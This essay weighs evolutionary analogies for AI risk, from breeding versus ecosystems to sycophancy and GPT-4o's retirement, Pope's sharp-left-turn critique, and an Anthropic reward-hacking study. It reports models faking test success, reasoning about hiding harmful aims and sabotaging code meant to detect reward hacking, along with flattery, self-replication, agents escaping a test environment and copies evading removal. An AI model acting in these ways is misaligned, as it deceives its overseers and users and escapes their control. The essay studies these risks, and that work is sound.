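In the fox experiment, one institute selected by one main criterion, whereas AI models have many selectors with different aims. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels address this problem in a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its abstract, reprinted in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control.

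Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give Tierra as one example of an ecosystem. In this computer simulation, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites that exploited other programs appeared, although nobody had designed them. Tierra ran in a closed environment, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that some methods for building AI are now moving towards open ecosystems. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites the code of a programming agent and tests the new version, which can then serve as a starting point for further versions.

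Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding, because people chose the two sets of programming problems on which agents' scores largely determine which of them have offspring. The table compares four cases.

| Case | What varies | What determines which variants spread | Who or what controls copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belyaev's foxes | Foxes | A test of tameness | The breeders |
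| Darwin Gödel Machine | Programming agents | Scores on programming problems | The researchers |
| Market for chatbots | Models | Users' choices and companies' decisions | Companies, or anyone with a copy if the parameters are public |
| Tierra | Small programs | Success at copying themselves | The programs, within a closed system |

Boudry quotes three of the paper's objections to the comparison with domestication. The first is that breeders select animals for traits that don't make them harder to control, such as the taste of their milk, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, and people control animals through superior intelligence. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed the best players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves in a game, so we can infer little from it about agents that can send messages and run other programs.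 The foxes are also only partly reassuring. They show that people can select directly for tameness, but nobody was trying to make the foxes cleverer than their keepers at the same time.

The second objection concerns models whose parameters are public. Anyone can copy and modify them, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that thousands of people, many of them with no plan, bred the traditional varieties of dogs and crops. He thinks that having many selectors makes it less likely that all AI systems will develop in one direction, such as towards selfishness. That seems right, but serious harm would not require all of them to do so, and a few of the people selecting models may want dangerous ones.

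The third objection is that selection continues after release. A company may select for docility, and an online platform may then choose whichever version keeps people engaged longest or gets past filters. Boudry accepts that this can do harm, but compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive. In his view, the cause is the human desire for profit, and calling the product selfish explains nothing. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicating substance. Who is in control matters for deciding whom to regulate, but much less for the person who becomes dependent on the product.

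Müller, Steels and Szathmáry continued the exchange in July 2026 with *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and tests may miss rare disasters. If a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses, developers who test it 10,000 times have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure, but 100 million uses would produce about a thousand failures.

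Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour and appearance. This comparison leaves out a difference in scale. A dog that unexpectedly bites injures one or two people, whereas a company can run copies of a model on thousands of computers, and every copy has the same flaw.

The two sides also interpret self-copying differently. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They say this ability could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin, although the ability itself did not come from evolution. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped their test environment, but natural selection would also require copies that met Lewontin's conditions.

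If such copies did spread, attempts to remove them could make the problem worse, because the copies best at avoiding removal would survive. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way. Boudry accepts this and thinks some systems will probably go feral eventually. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, without a permanent winner, and he supports a ban on releasing agents that replicate themselves. Domestic animals offer some support for both sides. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of research on feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can make organisms less able to thrive in nature, but that some have established themselves there anyway.

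The distinction between breeding and ecosystems helps regulators little unless they can tell when one is turning into the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call the distinction useful but ask for measurable limits. They propose that risk assessments examine the whole system around a model as well as the model's own capabilities. For instance, an assessor could ask whether an agent can make modified copies of itself and who can stop those copies from running.

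### Users and companies as selectors

Today's market for chatbots is closer to breeding than to Tierra. Users choose among models, and companies decide which models to offer and what to change in the next ones. But users and companies don't always want the same thing. If users prefer models that flatter them, flattery could spread even if every company disapproved of it.

Boudry and Friederich point out that competition does not have to make products more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Passengers valued safety, regulators enforced it, and airlines that neglected it lost business. Pan Am, for example, went bankrupt partly because of security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. Nuclear power also became safer as the industry developed. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and engineers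 understand neural networks less well than aeroplanes and reactors.

A plane crash is also public and nobody wants one, whereas a student who is told that a weak essay is excellent may be pleased with the chatbot. If the essay later gets a low mark, the student may blame the teacher. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more inclined to return to the sycophantic model. Customer preferences, which helped make flying safer, could therefore make chatbots more flattering.

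The Price equation separates the effect of users' choices from the effect of companies' decisions. Suppose two models each have half the market, and one flatters in 10 per cent of its responses and the other in 20 per cent, so the average is 15 per cent. If some users switch and the more flattering model's share rises to 60 per cent, the average rises to 16 per cent. If the company that lost users then makes its model flatter in 15 per cent of responses to win them back, the average rises to 18 per cent. Users' choices added one percentage point through selection, and the company's change to its model added two through the transmission term.

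In this example the company's reaction matters more than the switching that prompted it. If the maker of the more flattering model had instead reduced its flattery to 10 per cent for the sake of candour, the average would have fallen to 10 per cent despite the users' preference. Companies can therefore resist the pressure that selection by users creates, but they risk losing customers.

Developers have to notice the pressure toward flattery first, and OpenAI did not notice it in time with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Any company that keeps whichever version users rate higher or return to more often could make the same mistake repeatedly, without anyone deciding that the model should flatter.

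Other customers select against flattery. A firm that uses a model to check its accounts loses money if the model agrees with a wrong figure. Bad publicity also discourages flattery, as it did after the April update. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has encouraged companies to build better aligned models, meaning models that behave more as people intend, and that scores on alignment tests have risen. But higher scores are evidence of less flattery only if the tests measure it and do not rely on users' immediate approval.

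### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

Users later influenced OpenAI's decisions about GPT-4o directly. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In the company's tests with prompts designed to elicit sycophancy, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies less than 6 per cent of the time, compared with 14.5 per cent for GPT-4o. But many users protested. Some missed the older model's warmth and described the change as losing a friend, while others had built their work around GPT-4o. Within days OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying customers. It also made GPT-5 warmer, and said its internal tests found no increase in sycophancy.

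OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, along with several other models. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also said that comments from people who preferred the model's style and warmth had influenced the design of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o thus kept it available in ChatGPT for about six more months. This is a mild case of Hendrycks's prediction that a system will last longer if people are reluctant to switch it off. It is weaker evidence that the market favours flattery, because GPT-4o differed from GPT-5 in many ways. Users may have wanted its familiar style or its help with creative writing more than its praise. The protesters may also have been unrepresentative, since few people were still using the model when it was retired.

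The episode is still far from reproduction. GPT-4o stayed available for longer, but it did not produce a new model, and the copies that served its users were identical, so there were no differences to select among. The influence on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is closer to inheritance, because a trait that users liked in one model became a goal for later ones. But people read the complaints, decided which qualities to keep and tried to leave out the sycophancy. OpenAI also remained in control, since it restored the model and later withdrew it although some users objected.

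One reprieve is also weak evidence of a trend. The case for selection by attachment would be stronger if the models people grew fond of tended to stay available longer and have more successors like them. The situation would be closer to what Hendrycks fears if companies then could not retire those models or change their character.

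## Whether human evolution predicts what trained models will want

Hendrycks's prediction is about which AI systems will spread, but another argument from evolution concerns what a single model will want after training. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, yet people eat sweets and use contraception. By analogy, rewarding a model for helpful answers might produce one that wants something other than to help.

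### From fitness to flattery

Biologists say that natural selection favours inclusive fitness. An individual's inclusive fitness depends on the copies of its genes that it passes on through its own offspring, and also on those it adds by helping relatives to reproduce. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured humans with higher inclusive fitness.
2. Humans nevertheless came to want other things, such as sweet food and sex, and still want them when they do nothing for fitness.
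3. Training also selects by outward results, whatever mechanism inside the model produces them.
4. So trained models may come to want things other than what training rewarded.

In this section, a system "wants" an outcome if it tends to bring that outcome about in many circumstances, whether or not it feels anything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's thesis is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, they use squirrels to explain how selection for fitness produces desires for other things. Ancestral squirrels with a slight instinct to hide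 nuts survived more winters, so the instinct spread. A squirrel that hid nuts because it wanted descendants would have had to work out that it must first live until spring. That would take a brain with concepts such as winter and mating, and squirrels had to survive the winter long before they could have evolved one.

These instincts are crude. Yudkowsky and Soares cite studies in which squirrels left more than 70 per cent of their hidden nuts unrecovered. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but they ignored visible leaks that experimenters had silenced.

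Yudkowsky and Soares explain human tastes in the same way. Natural selection could more easily produce genes that connect sweetness to pleasure than genes for a concept of nutrition, and for our ancestors sweetness was a good sign of nutritious food. It became a poor sign once people learned to make sweets. Sweetness is what Yudkowsky and Soares call a proxy, something that went along with fitness in the past but can stop doing so.

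Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent, like evolution, strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves the score. Developers might hope for a model that praises people when praise would help them, but Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that training has produced something like an impulse to flatter, which can persist even when a user is losing touch with reality. They add that the training data do not clearly distinguish between helping people and getting people to say they have been helped.

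However, flattery is a poor example of the argument's conclusion, which is about a mismatch between what training rewards and what the model ends up wanting. Yudkowsky and Soares say that training often rewarded flattery, so a model with an impulse to flatter wants what training rewarded. The mismatch in this case is between the reward and what the developers intended.

### Differences that Yudkowsky and Soares grant

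In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe several ways training differs from natural selection. A genome, as Buckman also noted, holds far less information than a large model's parameters. Natural selection must work through genes that influence how a brain grows, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly.

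Yudkowsky and Soares think the small size of the genome helps to explain human friendship. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, but the genome was too small to encode everything they would need to fake it. Genes that made people into real friends were a simpler solution. Gradient descent is less strongly biased towards simple solutions, because a model can store huge numbers of conversational patterns. A model might therefore learn to talk like a friend without becoming one.

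Human evolution and pretraining also involve different tasks. Our ancestors had to cooperate and compete in small groups, whereas pretraining rewards predicting text. A model can predict what drunk people will say without being drunk, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it can similarly imitate kindness without being kind.

They use these differences to argue that models are unlikely to acquire human virtues. But the same differences also make human desires weaker evidence of what models will want, because a process that adjusts every parameter might fit a model more closely to its reward. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that squirrels are only one example of how growing a mind can go wrong, and that any method of growing one will probably run into complications. That may be true, but it is a claim about training, so evidence from training would support it better than evidence from squirrels.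 They themselves recommend using narrow biological analogies carefully and warn against generic ones.

### How far humans are from fitness

Humans clearly want things other than fitness, since they seldom think about their genes when deciding what to eat. It is less clear that these desires have led them to act in ways that reduce their fitness. The human population now exceeds eight billion, which suggests that desires for food, sex and children have so far served human fitness well. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit observes that evolution kept brains mostly aligned with fitness in every other species.

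Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, points out that selection also limits culture. For example, religious orders whose members have no children stayed small. But he thinks this limit worked better when culture changed slowly, and that many more people now belong to cultures that are bad at reproduction.

The argument requires only that a desire can promote reproductive fitness under old conditions and stop doing so when new options appear, not that humans have already failed at reproduction. Contraception, for example, lets people satisfy a desire for sex without having children. Defenders of the argument expect a similar change in AI systems when they move from answering questions to inventing technology and running their own projects. A desire that led to good behaviour in a chatbot might then be easier to satisfy in other ways.

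### Genomes, brains and training runs

The step from evolution to training has drawn the most detailed objection. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that the two processes act on different things. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted jump in AI abilities, discussed below.) Natural selection changes genomes. A genome specifies a brain that can learn and some innate rewards, such as the pleasure of sweetness. The brain then learns for a lifetime. Even at two updates a second, it would make about 1.2 billion in 20 years. Gradient descent, by contrast, changes the network that does the learning.

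Children come to want ice cream by tasting and enjoying it, not by inheriting the desire from ancestors who ate it. Pope therefore argues that ancestral and modern humans are the products of different "training runs", because each person learns afresh. On this view, evolution did not train humans in one environment and release them into another. Comparing ancestral with modern humans therefore tells us little about how a single trained model will behave when its inputs change.

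This objection clarifies that the child's desire for ice cream matches the reward, which is pleasure, but the reward no longer matches fitness. The AI counterpart is a reward that fails to capture what developers want, such as thumbs-up ratings that favour flattery. The ice cream example does not show a learner coming to want something other than its reward.

Pope considers learning within a lifetime a much better guide to AI than evolution, but that comparison can be worrying too. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees that evolution is not a great analogy and prefers a fictional story. In one version, an intelligent designer creates humans on the African savannah 100,000 years ago. She wants them to have high fitness, so she gives them a powerful ability to learn and sensible innate rewards, including pain from injury and pleasure from eating sugar. She tests and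 adjusts the design, then leaves them alone.

If the designer came back today, she would find people refusing to walk under ladders out of superstition, exploring imaginary worlds in video games and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. She corresponds to an AI developer, and learning within a lifetime corresponds to training. The story avoids Pope's objection because it doesn't rely on genomes or natural selection. However, it assumes that the designer leaves for 100,000 years. Developers who kept watching could intervene at the first sign of trouble, so the comparison applies mainly to AI systems that people eventually allow to act on their own.

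Mowshowitz doesn't find it reassuring that each person is a fresh learner. He argues that if what a learner wants depends so heavily on its data and training conditions, developers should worry, because they keep changing both.

Other critics reply that direct control over every parameter is not enough, because the problem is how a model behaves in situations that training did not cover. In the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues, direct control did not stop the model from copying wrong suggestions later. Pope's objection therefore removes much of the support that human evolution gave the argument, but it does not show that the conclusion is false.

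### One species and many tests

Humans are the only species whose technology has separated its desires from fitness on such a scale. This one case may show that such a separation is possible, but it can't show how often it happens or how likely it is in AI. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think that if evolution started again from roughly the level of jellyfish, it would almost certainly not produce the same results.

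Hunger, sexual desire and curiosity can each lead people away from fitness, but they are not independent cases, because they arose in the same species and all became misleading when the same civilisation gave people new options. The beavers that ignored silent leaks are more independent evidence that proxies fail under artificial conditions, though they don't show that an animal will find new ways to satisfy its desires, as humans did.

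The philosopher William MacAskill points out that developers try to make models behave well in new situations, whereas evolution was not trying to produce beings that would pursue fitness in new environments. Developers can observe a model in many environments, including some designed to provoke misbehaviour. They can also shape it throughout training, examine some of its inner workings and train it not to seek power.

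Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares's book reply that the comparison with evolution is one part of its argument and shows only that the link between training and the resulting desires is complicated and poorly understood. The book adds that some problems are hard to notice or fix, and that others might appear only after an AI has thought for a long time, changed itself or built other AIs.

Testing might not reveal such problems. One defender compares testing a model to testing a general who may be planning a coup by giving him command of one battalion at a time. His good behaviour with a battalion would not show what he would do with an army. This difficulty is serious, but it applies to any agent that can recognise when it has enough power to succeed, however it acquired its aims, so human evolution adds little to the argument.

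Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, suggests breeding as a better comparison, as Boudry and Friederich do. He thinks people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely show those traits across the present range of human behaviour, but might not if their abilities far exceeded those of current humans. If he is right, the outcome probably depends on how carefully people do the selecting and how capable the system becomes.

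A more basic objection is that a capable AI might not want anything. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* says the book never establishes that such an AI must want something, but also describes an Anthropic report that might be evidence that models are starting to want things. According to the review, models graded transcripts after being told that the author would be punished for a negative verdict, and they gave positive verdicts about 74 per cent of the time. When a positive verdict would lead to punishment instead, the figure fell to 3 per cent.

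If this account is accurate, the models' verdicts depended on what would happen to the author. But people also hesitate to have others punished, so the models could have copied this leniency from human writing. The result is weak evidence about how reward shapes what models want.

### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Soares predicted a "sharp left turn". He expects an AI to become able at some point to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, much as humans reached the Moon although natural selection had never favoured the best rocket engineers. He also expects the training that had kept the AI well behaved to stop working then.

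Yudkowsky gives a reason why abilities might carry over to new situations better than good aims do. False beliefs lead to failed predictions, which reveal the mistake, as when a bridge collapses because an engineer overestimated its strength. There is no similar correction for an aim that earns full reward in every training example. As long as helpful answers win approval, a model that wants approval receives the same reward as one that wants to help.

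Pope explains the human jump by cultural transmission. When most animals die, everything they have learned is lost, and only slow changes to the genome accumulate. Humans began to pass on some of what they learned. Pope calculates that if only one ten-thousandth of the 1.2 billion updates in each generation survived in culture, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. On this account, human brains had always been able to learn quickly, and the jump came from culture preserving what they learned rather than from a sudden improvement in the brains themselves.

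Pope sees no comparable waste in AI. Developers put most of their computation into a large training run, rather than training millions of small models, deleting them and making one slight change to the next generation's design. He compares arguing from evolution to worrying that cars will explode because one manufacturer used landmines as hubcaps, a danger other manufacturers can avoid by not using landmines.

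He accepts that AI could still improve very quickly, either because AI systems help with AI research or because they collect new training data. But he expects these changes to be less abrupt than the human one and easier to study in advance. He also expects methods for controlling models to keep working. He pairs each of eight such methods with each of 11 recent technical advances and expects no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs. Mowshowitz replies that people fear a different situation, in which methods that still work after a change of hardware or optimiser could fail on a system much more capable than its supervisors.

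Kulveit disputes Pope's history, noting that other animals also pass on more than genes. Their young imitate them, mothers pass on hormones and microbes, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of a monkey's brain, about 10 per cent of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which Kulveit takes as a sign of a large capacity for imitation. He finds it suspicious that only humans gained so much from passing on learned behaviour if it was so valuable and other species already had the means.

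He considers it at least as plausible that culture began to evolve in its own right. Once people copied some ideas faster than they forgot them, ideas could vary and compete, which led to advances such as fire, language and specialised work. To illustrate the difference, he imagines a spell 128 bits long that gives a 50 per cent fitness advantage to anyone who repeats it exactly. Our ancestors might have been able to copy far longer messages and still gained nothing until someone came across the spell. Progress would then be sudden even though the capacity to transmit knowledge had not changed.

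A commenter answered that the channels Kulveit lists are far weaker than speech. Young beavers do not learn to build from a dam, and imitation conveys how to do something but not why it works. This makes Pope's explanation more plausible, since speech may have been what allowed knowledge to accumulate, but it does not show that transmission alone caused the change. Kulveit's main point is that we don't understand the human case well enough to rule out something similar in AI.

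He also doubts that current training is efficient. In 2023, what a user taught GPT-4 in one conversation did not carry over to the next. A method that let models retain what they learn during use might therefore bring a large gain.

Byrnes argues that Pope explains how humans transmit ideas but leaves out how they select good ideas and build on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics despite receiving no new data. Early in 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available models did not yet combine all three abilities to any significant degree, but warned that this could soon change. AI systems that did combine them could go far beyond existing human knowledge, which is a reason to expect rapid progress whatever caused the jump in human capabilities.

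Pope concludes that once we understand the sudden jump in human capabilities and know that its cause is absent from AI, we should not use evolution to forecast AI. Mowshowitz thinks this goes too far. He argues that we would surely find a sudden jump in AI less likely if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and most people had consciously pursued genetic fitness, so what actually happened must be some evidence. He also thinks that AI systems improving AI research would closely resemble humans teaching humans, which would make the comparison relevant to one of the routes to rapid progress that Pope himself describes.

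The strength of this evidence depends on what caused the human jump in abilities. Suppose someone gives a sudden jump in AI abilities a probability of 20 per cent before considering human history. If the human jump was twice as likely in a world where learning systems tend to jump as in one where they do not, the probability should rise to 33 per cent. If Pope is right that wasted learning made the human jump likely in either world, it should stay at 20 per cent. Since nobody has settled the cause, a small increase seems more reasonable than none or a large one. Measurements of how AI abilities grow are better evidence.

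### Predictions other than disaster

A critic of the argument asked whether the comparison with evolution predicts anything about AI apart from doom. It does not, for instance, help anyone to choose between Adam and a close variant of it. Defenders replied with a list of parallels, including these:

| In neural networks | In biology |
|---|---|
| A model fits its training data closely and does badly on other data | A species adapts to one habitat and does badly elsewhere |
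| A model loses an old skill when it trains on a new task | A species loses structures that a new environment makes useless |
| Training works best with steps that are neither too large nor too small | Evolution works best with mutation rates that are neither too high nor too low |
| Training a model to resist deliberately misleading inputs often lowers its general performance | Antibiotic-resistant bacteria lose out to ordinary ones when there is no antibiotic |

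These similarities are real, but they do not show that biology could have predicted the networks' behaviour, because researchers already knew about it. The critic made the same complaint and said that the brain was a better guide. Research on brains inspired convolutional networks, which are widely used to recognise images, and experience replay, in which a program learns again from stored episodes. The critic knew of no comparable advance inspired by evolution. Evolution strategies might count, but they are a way to train models by selection, not a way to predict what gradient descent will do.

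More specifically, one defender of the analogy predicted that a model's training steps should become smaller if it grows more complex as it learns, because more complex organisms generally have lower mutation rates per unit of DNA. Developers do usually reduce the step size during training, but they knew this worked before anyone made the argument. A better test would be to check whether smaller steps still help when the model's complexity stays the same, which the defender left open.

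Even a successful prediction of this kind would be weak evidence about what models want. Evolution and training both make small improvements and can lose what they no longer select for. These similarities would explain many of the parallels, but they don't determine whether a model rewarded for helpful answers will want to help.

### Reward hacking that spreads to other behaviour

Experiments on language models can test the conclusion without relying on human history. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task as intended. They told a pretrained model about possible hacks, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training.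 One hack made a program stop early and report success, so it appeared to pass its tests.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the reward did not target. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to hide harmful aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Further training with RLHF on ordinary conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved in some agentic tasks.

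When the training prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the model still hacked more than 99 per cent of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The reward and the amount of cheating were much the same with or without this prompt, so selection for cheating cannot by itself explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the model had learned in pretraining to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that cheating strengthened that other conduct mainly when it went against the developers' wishes.

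This explanation has no close counterpart in the evolution of squirrels or humans, because it depends on imitation. A pretrained model has already learned from a great deal of writing about what sort of person cheats, and that affects what it learns from a reward.

The experiment does not show that ordinary training gives models stable goals of their own. The researchers told the model about the hacks, chose tasks where the hacks worked and designed tests that gave it opportunities to misbehave. A model that reasons about harmful aims might also be playing the part of a cheat, without having an aim that would persist in other circumstances.

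The results do show that reinforcement learning can produce harmful tendencies that the reward did not target. This supports a modest version of the argument's conclusion without appeal to evolution. It also gives developers remedies to test. In the experiment, preventing the hacks, using more varied safety training and presenting the hacks as acceptable all reduced the wider misbehaviour.
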